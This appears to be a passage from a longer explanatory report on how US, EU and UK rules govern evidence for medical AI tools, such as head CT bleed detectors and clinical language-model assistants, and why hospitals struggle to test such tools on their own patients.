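Regulators require evidence on a particular task only if the maker declares a medical purpose for its product and no exemption applies. A company that sells a tool for detecting bleeding on scans has to show how well the tool finds bleeding, but one that sells a general-purpose model can usually avoid this by not offering the model for medical use, even if it can read the same scans. US law exempts many tools that give clinicians advice, while EU law covers more of them.

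### Intended use and the US exemption

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention from the label, the advertising and what the company tells customers. Under a 2021 rule, a company whose device is already legally on sale does not take on a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use the device in other ways. The law is less clear for a company that knows radiologists upload scans to its general-purpose model, which the FDA has never reviewed.

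Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
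4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency applies these conditions. For example, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device.

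The fourth condition has the most to do with evidence. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the data behind the software, the results of validation studies, and any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The maker of an exempt tool doesn't have to send this evidence to the FDA for review, but is expected to give it to the clinician.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but clinicians can't see which information it uses, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or what each recommendation is based on. The FDA considers it a device for those reasons. The amount of training data doesn't change that, because clinicians still can't judge whether the results apply to the patient.

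### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a slightly corrected version on January 29. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, generally failed the third condition. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy, called enforcement discretion, is not a permanent exemption, and the FDA could reverse it without a new law.

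The policy has limits, and a small change to the task can bring a tool back under the FDA's oversight.

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Similar software it does |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and artery problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
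| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |

Urgency matters because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check a recommendation. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. It lists software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, even if the software uses only information from the patient's record. By that reading, a sepsis alarm like Epic's needs FDA review. A score for readmission within 30 days is harder to classify, because it is less urgent than a sepsis alarm but covers a much shorter period than a one-year forecast.

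The new policy could matter for language models in radiology. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute tells Carey that he considers it a reversal of the 2022 position on two uses. Software that turns a radiologist's notes into a summary with a suggested diagnosis may no longer need clearance, so a hospital could buy it without anyone outside the company having checked how often that diagnosis is wrong.

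Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on January 7 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Device applications still need performance data, but makers now have less general advice on what to collect.

### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

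If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category for devices of low or moderate risk. Software that alerts doctors to suspected strokes on CT took this route in 2018, and makers of software that detects bleeding have since used the resulting category. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

To get clearance for a tool that detects bleeding on head CT, the maker usually runs it on stored scans from several sites, has expert radiologists decide which scans show bleeding, and reports the tool's sensitivity and specificity. The rules for this category also call for evidence that the software is effective at triage, such as a shorter wait before a clinician reviews a flagged scan. Makers often aim to show that the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity both lie entirely above 80%. A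 tool that flagged 90 of 100 bleeds would meet the sensitivity target because its interval starts at about 82%. If it had flagged 45 of 50, its sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would start at about 78% and miss the target.

This is evidence on the task, but it doesn't have to show that patients live longer or recover better, because the legal question is whether the device is as safe and effective as its predicate for the same use. If the predicate is meant to move suspicious scans up the queue, the new product must do the same. Whether earlier reading saves lives depends on the whole stroke service, including how quickly a surgeon can operate.

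Makers also rarely test a new product and its predicate on the same scans. They can compare the two products' purposes and designs on paper, then test only the new one. A buyer therefore can't rank cleared products by the figures in their clearance documents, because one company may have tested on easier scans than another. Those figures also don't guarantee that a product will perform as well locally, as the Danish hospital found with RAPID ICH.

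A chain of predicates can also lower standards over time. Suppose the FDA accepts a bleed detector with a sensitivity of 92%, then one with 90% because it is close to the first, then one with 88% because it is close to the second. Each drop is only two percentage points, but the third detector misses 12% of bleeds, 50% more than the first. A fixed minimum performance for the category would limit this drift.

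### Preapproved change plans

A maker normally has to seek a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because developers can improve it by retraining it every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

In the plan's three parts, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of a bleeding detector might plan to retrain it on scans from new CT machines. It could promise to test each version on a locked set of scans, and to release it under the plan only if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity doesn't fall by more than one percentage point. If a version passes, the maker can release it without another application.

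The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker couldn't use it to turn a tool that reorders the queue into one that clears scans without a radiologist. A hospital considering a product with such a plan should ask to see the planned changes and pass marks, so it knows which updates to expect and retest.

These plans suit a product whose maker controls the model, but they are harder to apply when the product uses another company's language model, because the maker may not know what the next version will change. The maker can keep using a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, or treat each new version as a change that needs testing.

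### The FDA and language models

The FDA has authorized at least one device that contains a language model. It cleared UpDoc V1.0, a prescription product for managing insulin in adults, on December 23, 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). UpDoc, which announced the clearance six months later, calls its product the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

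Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes an app that guides patients by voice or text through changes to their insulin dose, under a plan set by their doctor. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the language model handles only the conversation. This design makes the dose calculation, the riskiest part, easy to test because the same inputs always produce the same dose. The conversation still needs testing, since even a correct formula gives a wrong dose if the language model records a blood sugar of 115 as 150.

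UpDoc's description of its platform is much broader than its insulin clearance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) quotes the company's description of a platform that lets clinicians deploy AI agents for various care tasks. A hospital that bought the platform for another task, such as adjusting blood pressure drugs, couldn't rely on the insulin clearance as evidence.

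The FDA has no settled policy on devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and it accepted comments until October 19 (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA says on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications.

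The FDA is considering judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). One is how strongly the software directs a user toward an action, up to taking the action itself. The other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A summary of a headache guideline would be low on both scales, and an agent that prescribed clot-dissolving drugs would be high on both.

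Generative AI is harder to test than a bleeding detector, which takes one kind of scan and gives one of a few outputs, so its maker can test a representative sample. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's acknowledgment that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA suggests assessing a device's competency instead, through benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation, a little like licensing a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision. The value of this approach would depend on how demanding the clinical stage was.

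Another idea is a shared file on a foundation model, the large model that a company builds a product on. A developer such as OpenAI could give the FDA confidential technical information once, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications, which could save a lot of repeated paperwork. But the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

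The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This approach works best if users notice and report errors. A radiologist who reads every scan will find the bleeds that a detector missed, but a doctor may never notice that a chatbot left out a test. If a model made a severe error in one of every 1,000 answers and users reported 1% of those errors, 100,000 answers would contain about 100 severe errors but lead to only about one report.

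### Disclosure rules for software in patient records

A separate US rule has required some makers to disclose how they built and tested their tools, whether or not the tools are medical devices. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification program for patient record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs.

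Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) has required certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, to give users 31 facts about the tool. These include who developed and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how its developers validated it, how well it performs and how they will maintain it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The rule doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a developer can comply even if the tool performs badly, as long as they disclose its performance.

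ONC is now removing both the disclosure and risk-management duties. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed in December 2025 to cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the requirements for these AI "model cards". The final rule, HTI-5, cuts only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the model card requirements. ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026, and both duties end on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

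A hospital that uses certified software therefore has a federal right to request this information for only a few more weeks. After that, it will have to require the same information in its contracts. In the meantime, it would be sensible to save the model card for every predictive tool it already runs, because the card records what the developer promised.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also starts from the purpose the maker declares on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. Software is a device if the maker intends it to serve a medical purpose for individual patients, such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that only stores records or retrieves articles from a library usually isn't. The EU has no general exemption for decision support that explains its reasoning to doctors, so some tools that don't need FDA review need approval in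 Europe.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. It goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body must check the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark that allows its sale.

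The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation of the device's safety, performance and benefits for its intended purpose. For a bleeding detector, this means showing that the output relates to a real clinical condition, that the software processes scans correctly, and that it gives accurate results in the intended patients. The maker must also consider the available alternatives. It doesn't always have to run a new clinical study, and it doesn't have to show that the device outperforms a rival product. Once the device is on the market, the maker must keep collecting clinical data.

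A CE mark isn't always proof of this level of scrutiny. Some software that the MDR places in a higher class can remain on sale until the end of 2028 under the older, weaker rules, if its maker has met certain conditions. A hospital should ask for the certificate and check which law it refers to.

The AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must check. The maker will have to manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records, allow human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Hospitals will have to follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

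These duties were due to start on August 2, 2027, for AI in medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including systems that triage emergency patients, the new date is December 2, 2027. The MDR still applies during the delay, so a bleeding detector needs clinical evidence now.

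The EU may also loosen its device rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR that would put some software in lower classes and reduce overlap with the AI Act. The current classes apply until Parliament and the member states adopt the changes.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under 2002 regulations based on the EU's older rules. Some software that would need a notified body under the MDR can be in class I, the lowest-risk class, where the maker itself declares that the product complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

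The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to learn how to regulate products that don't fit the existing rules. Makers and regulators work together on a small number of real products to find out what evidence such products need, for example on invented content or on changes in performance after installation. One tool in the first group used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Taking part isn't approval, and a hospital shouldn't accept it as evidence that a product works.

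Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. Other planned reforms would make it easier to sell some devices that trusted foreign regulators have already approved. These devices would become available sooner, but their approval would rely more on foreign evidence, which may include no British patients.

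### The three head CT tools

The emergency department's three offers fall under very different rules.

| Tool | United States | European Union | Does the maker need evidence on head CT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding classifier | Medical device with 510(k) clearance | Medical device, class IIa or higher | Yes, in both |
| General-purpose multimodal model with no declared medical purpose | No clearance for reading scans | Not a medical device as sold; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply | No |
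| Clinical assistant that searches the literature | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Usually outside the MDR if it only retrieves information; a device if its purpose is to advise on individual patients | No, because it doesn't read scans |

The classifier's maker has to supply evidence on the task. The multimodal model's maker would need the same kind of evidence if it began to advertise the model for finding bleeds, because software that analyzes a medical image does not meet the first condition of the US exemption. The FDA's list of devices includes software that uses images to distinguish strokes caused by bleeding from those caused by a blocked artery.

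Whether the clinical assistant counts as a medical device depends on what it does with a question. Suppose a patient taking a blood thinner has a brain bleed. An assistant that displays the current guideline on reversing the drug is close to a reference work. One that reads the patient's record and tells the doctor which antidote to give now is much closer to the FDA's examples of devices, because it directs an urgent treatment. The same product could do both within a minute, depending on what the doctor types.

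The assistant may still fall outside the exemption if it is given a radiologist's report instead of the scan. The FDA lists as a device any software that uses reported findings from a suspected stroke patient's head CT to decide whether to start a specific drug or transfer the patient to a major stroke center.

### Models without a declared medical purpose

The main difficulty is that device law requires a product to be safe and effective for its declared purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its maker may disclaim medical ones. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, writes that generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight until then, but professional use of ChatGPT Health could change this for OpenAI.

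As a result, the product with the least evidence on a task can face the lightest rules. A company that tests its model on head CTs and advertises the results risks having it regulated as a medical device. A company that publishes nothing about head CTs has fewer obligations, even though doctors can upload the same scans to its model.

Requiring the maker of a general-purpose model to test it on every possible task isn't practical either. MedHELM lists 121 medical tasks. If each needed only 114 positive cases, the number in the head CT example, the maker would have to collect almost 14,000 positive cases and many more negative ones. It would also have to rerun the tests for every version, and might release another model before finishing.

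The AI Act partly deals with this by moving responsibility to whoever gives the model its medical purpose. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, but they don't have to test the models on medical tasks. If a hospital changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the hospital can become subject to the provider's duties once they take effect.

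The MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs at the required level of performance. Several CE-marked products find bleeds on head CTs, so a hospital would struggle to justify building its own tool for that task from a general-purpose model.

A more workable approach is to approve a product for a named task, even if it contains a broad model. UpDoc's clearance follows this pattern, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* includes an Aidoc triage product, built on a foundation model, that the FDA cleared in 2026. The maker chooses the task and supplies evidence for it, so the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the underlying model is good at medicine in general. This approach fits with choosing tools by task, but it doesn't cover doctors who upload scans to an ordinary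 chatbot.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The leaders of the two US agencies that relaxed the rules in 2026 are among those who want lighter ones. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when the new guidance came out, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the FDA made these substantial changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

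Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote into the exemption, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The old treatment of single recommendations also gave makers an incentive to offer worse advice. If only one antibiotic was suitable, a maker could stay within the exemption by listing several. The new policy removes that incentive.

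ONC argues for dropping model cards on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. It expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of patient record software, broadly welcomed the final rule.

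Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters opposed removing the model cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. This is a strong reply to ONC, because buyers need to know how a tool was tested even if no doctor reads the card. ONC could have kept a shorter card for buyers, with less paperwork but the most useful facts. Its appeal to FDA oversight is also weak where the FDA has just reduced its review, since a tool can now be exempt from that review and lose its model card in the same year.

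Nonalgorithmic also argues for outside checks, using records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These weren't necessarily all AI errors, because such a system may be designed to pass uncertain cases to a person. The public learned how much the human review mattered only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

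Lighter rules are easiest to justify for tools that show a doctor the relevant guideline or study and leave time to read it. Doctors can then catch a wrong answer fairly easily, and a long review could keep a better version off the market. The case for strict rules is much stronger for software that reads scans or raises urgent alarms, because doctors can't check the reasoning in time and a missed bleed can kill. The FDA's January guidance broadly follows this division. Its weakness is that it can exempt a tool whose maker says doctors can check the advice but has never tested whether they do. A hospital that buys such a tool has to find out for itself whether its doctors check the advice.

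## What keeps hospitals from getting task-specific evidence?

A hospital needs staff, money and patient records to test an AI tool on the task it will be used for, and many hospitals are short of at least one of these. Some makers limit outsiders' access to their products, and clinicians often start using a tool before anyone at the hospital has assessed it. In 2024, about a third of US hospitals with prediction models did not test most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after installation.

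### Closed products

Researchers can send thousands of questions to a general-purpose model through its API, but for the first version of their comparison, Vishwanath and colleagues had to enter each question for OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI by hand in a web browser, which they say kept their samples small. Testing both products on 1,000 questions would require 2,000 entries, or almost 67 hours of work at two minutes each, and the researchers would have to start again after every major update.

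They also didn't know how the companies had built the assistants, so they could only guess why the assistants did worse. The search might have found the wrong material, or the underlying language model might have been weaker. A buyer would want to know which, because a company can fix a faulty search without replacing the model.

A missing API doesn't necessarily mean that a company opposes testing. Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues had to leave Doximity's assistant out of MedArena because it had no API, even though Doximity verifies the credentials of the clinicians who vote on MedArena and one of the study's authors works for the company.

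Access had improved for at least one team by June 2026, when Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence through an API. But OpenEvidence had helped plan that study, and says it refused an earlier request from the NYU team. If testers need a company's permission, the company can favor testers it expects to be friendly. Joel Selanikio, the Georgetown pediatrician, told Spichak that medicine lacks a framework for continually comparing clinical assistants with general-purpose models and with one another.

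A large hospital group has some leverage because it can refuse to buy an assistant unless the contract includes an API for testing and the right to publish the results. A small clinic probably can't insist on these terms by itself, but it could buy through a group that does.

### Patient records

An older review found that only 5% of language-model evaluations used real patient data. That share has probably risen, since newer benchmarks such as NOHARM and BRIDGE draw on real cases, but privacy rules still limit which models researchers can test.

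Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) describes an early version of MedHELM that tested only six models. The team couldn't send patient records to public online services, so it used models available inside Stanford Medicine's secure computing system. The two smallest couldn't run on eight private datasets, which accounts for all 16 missing results out of a planned 186. A model can therefore be absent from a test on real records for reasons unrelated to its quality.

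Small hospitals also have too few cases. A hospital that does 1,000 head CTs a year, 5% of them showing bleeding, sees 50 bleeds. It would need more than two years to collect the 114 needed to measure a detector's sensitivity to within five percentage points, and by then the maker might have replaced the product.

### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients?

A 2025 study in Health Affairs found that about 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used one from their health record supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet hospitals that buy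 a model have more need of a local test, because they know less about how the model was made.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, provide newer figures from the same national survey. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 71% had tested all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. Most of the rest didn't know whether anyone had tested their models. This was true of 15% of hospitals with predictive AI for accuracy and 21% for bias.

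The next table breaks the results down by type of hospital. Its figures fit the lower totals for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so it appears to count only those hospitals.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
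| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Using the leading supplier's record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another supplier's record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Small hospitals test less than large ones, but the gap in accuracy testing is only nine percentage points, compared with 35 points between independent hospitals and members of a system. A likely reason is that a small hospital in a large group can rely on the group's data scientists.

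The survey probably overstates how much hospitals know about how models perform on their own patients. Its question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital can answer yes if its health system tested a model at another site. Hospitals also report their own testing, and the survey doesn't define how thorough a test has to be.

UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a smaller survey of just over two dozen leaders, reports that 92% of health systems evaluate outside AI products before using them. But what they counted as evaluation ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests. UPMC is a large Pennsylvania hospital group with its own testing platform to promote.

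### Adoption is outpacing testing

Many hospitals have added language models without routinely testing their simpler predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, examined whether hospitals with predictive models tested most of them for accuracy, tested most for bias and monitored most after installation. In 2024, 46.7% did all three and 32.6% did none. Of those that did none, 28% had already built generative AI into their record systems.

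Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only AI built into the record system. On that narrower measure, use rose from 31.5% to 61%, almost doubling in a year.

Hospitals that use AI use it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes listed in the survey. A hospital that wanted evidence on each task would need about nine separate tests and have to repeat some after updates.

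Richwine and colleagues don't report how many hospitals tested their generative AI. The next survey round may provide that number, because AHA's *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* (2026) has separate questions about testing predictive and generative models. It also has a question about whether hospitals routinely use an algorithm that flags bleeding on head CT scans.

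### Money and staff

Small hospitals plan to spend a smaller share of an already smaller budget on overseeing AI. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm, large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI oversight, and small hospitals 2.3% (Advisory Board, 2025). If those budgets were $10 million for a large system and $1 million for a small hospital, the large system would spend $680,000 and the small hospital $23,000, which would not pay for one full-time data scientist.

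In the same survey, 80% of leaders said it was hard to verify sellers' claims without a formal oversight system, and 70% had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, a poor fit with the workflow or gaps in the data. A hospital can learn little from a pilot if it hasn't decided beforehand what would count as success.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, also identifies a lack of time, funding and training as barriers to overseeing AI. It cautions that the studies it covers don't establish that a lack of capacity causes the other weaknesses it found. Some hospitals with enough money may give testing a low priority.

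### Tools the hospital never chose

A hospital can't choose an AI tool based on task-specific evidence if its clinicians have already chosen one themselves. Vishwanath and colleagues note that much medical use of AI starts with clinicians and patients trying models on personal devices, well before an institution adopts them.

Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a December 2025 survey of 518 health professionals, including administrators. About 40% had encountered an unauthorized AI tool at work, and 17% had used one. One in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care.

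Wolters Kluwer (2026), which ran the survey, presents the results as a reason for clearer policies. The company sells UpToDate, so it gains if hospitals replace unofficial tools with paid ones. But some respondents may have been reluctant to admit breaking their employer's rules, so the survey could understate the true figures.

A ban alone would probably make such use even harder to detect. NYU Langone instead gave its clinicians a private GPT service, which also supplied the 100 real questions in the Nature Medicine comparison. A hospital with a similar service could test the next product it considers on its own clinicians' questions, as long as it protects patients' privacy.

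### Who pays for testing, and who answers for errors?

The results of a good test are useful to more hospitals than the one that pays for it. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and its results are worth $20,000 to each of ten similar hospitals. No single hospital would pay for the test, although the results are worth $200,000 to the ten together. If they split the bill, each would pay $5,000.

Companies that make medical AI have more to gain from rankings than from a single hospital's test. A company can advertise a first-place ranking to every hospital in the country, as AMBOSS did with its NOHARM result. A good result in one hospital's test persuades fewer buyers, and a bad result can lose the sale to that hospital.

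Doctors want someone to test AI tools, and they worry about being blamed for the tools' errors. In a November 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians, AMA (2025) found that 82% considered it important that a trusted body validate an AI tool and monitor it over time. The same share considered it important that they not be held liable for the tool's errors, and 83% wanted their malpractice insurance to cover its use. Fear of lawsuits gives doctors a good reason to want evidence, but they rarely have the data or time to produce it.

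Accreditation could give hospitals a stronger incentive. The Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). One of its five areas covers monitoring tools and validating that they perform safely. But certification is voluntary, so the hospitals that test least may never apply.

### Computing power and checking the output

Some hospitals can't run the model that did well in the published tests. In the November 2026 report by 林, the Beijing surgeon Chen Xiuyuan says many Chinese hospitals lack the computing power to run a large model on site, especially if thousands of staff use it at once. Gu Jinjie, who leads health-model development at the technology company Ant Group, says many hospitals bought dedicated AI machines that went unused because the models were huge and expensive to run.

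These are remarks at an Ant event, not survey results, and Ant was launching a model there that can run on a laptop. Still, they point to a problem with the evidence, because a hospital that has to use a smaller or compressed model can't rely on results for the full-size one.

Chen is more concerned about who checks the AI's conclusions. Hospitals guard against mistakes by having several people check the same work. If they keep all those checks after introducing AI, the AI may add to the staff's work instead of reducing it. If they remove some, they need to know which errors the remaining checks will catch, and few accuracy studies measure that.

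Responsibility can be unclear in US hospitals too. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may assume that another has tested the model. That might help explain why so many hospitals didn't know if their models had been tested.

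Staff also need somewhere to report the errors they find. In August 2026, the patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to problems with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network can warn one hospital about a fault that another has discovered, but hospitals can't calculate an error rate from its reports unless someone also counts how often people used the tool without a problem.

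### The objection from speed

Critics of strict evidence requirements can argue that patients lose out while hospitals wait, and that models change faster than researchers can publish studies. For example, the NYU team submitted its Nature Medicine comparison on December 1, 2025, and the journal published it on June 12, 2026, according to Spichak. The team replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 during the review, but Feng and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.5 in the month the paper came out.

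Waiting can also do harm. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists without it. If a program that screens 100,000 women a year delayed introducing an equally effective tool, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening for each year of delay. Some of those cancers would turn up later or never cause harm, but the delay could seriously harm other women.

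Adopting AI too quickly also causes problems. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm, which missed most sepsis cases in an outside test. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that hospitals are deploying AI faster than researchers can bring the evidence together, which makes it harder to tell lasting benefits from hype.

The objection is strong against requiring a trial that measures patient outcomes for every version of every tool, but much weaker against a short local test. Suppose a department that does 10,000 head CTs a year spends 12 weeks collecting scans before it turns on Tool A from the earlier example. In those weeks, the tool would have flagged about 106 bleeds. Radiologists still read all those scans, so the harm from the delay is a longer wait for some patients. If the test shows that a different product catches far more bleeds, the hospital avoids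 years of using the worse one. It can also avoid most of the delay by testing on stored scans.

### Faster ways to get evidence

Researchers can keep a standing set of test cases and run each new model on it. The RadLE team did this with its private radiology cases and had results for Gemini 3 Pro about three months after testing the previous models. But the work needs continued funding, and the project that hosts MedHELM's leaderboard stopped planning new evaluations in 2026.

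A standing test that depends on volunteers can also be slow. For MedArena, Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues collected 1,571 preferences on 12 models in about eight months. If the site showed all the models equally often, each took part in about 33 comparisons a month. A new model that won half of its comparisons in the first month could have a true win rate from about 33% to 67%. In November 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still led MedArena's ranking, while the NYU team was testing Gemini 3 Pro.

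Hospitals can also gather evidence while they introduce a tool. UW Health gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. A staggered rollout suits tools with a low risk of serious harm, such as scribes whose notes a doctor checks, but it would be a poor first test of software that decides whether patients can go home.

Evidence from testing an old version of an AI tool can shorten the test of a new one. For example, a hospital can run an updated bleeding detector on its stored scans. This works less well for language models, because clinicians may respond differently to the new version's answers.

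Shared testing could help small hospitals most. UPMC has built a platform called Ahavi that tests outside products on de-identified patient data before the group deploys them, but its announcement gives no results for any product. The national survey provides better evidence for sharing. Hospitals in a system were almost twice as likely as independent ones to test most of their models for accuracy.

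A shared laboratory can't test a tool on every hospital's scanners and patients, but it can make each hospital's own test much smaller. Suppose a laboratory finds that a bleed detector has a sensitivity of 92%. A small hospital runs it on 30 of its own scans with bleeding and investigates if it misses six or more. If the detector works as well there as in the laboratory, it will miss that many only about 3% of the time. If its sensitivity at the hospital is only 64%, about what two of the Stockholm products achieved, it will miss six or more about 98% of the time. A hospital that sees 50 bleeds a year could collect 30 scans in a little over seven months, or use archived scans immediately.
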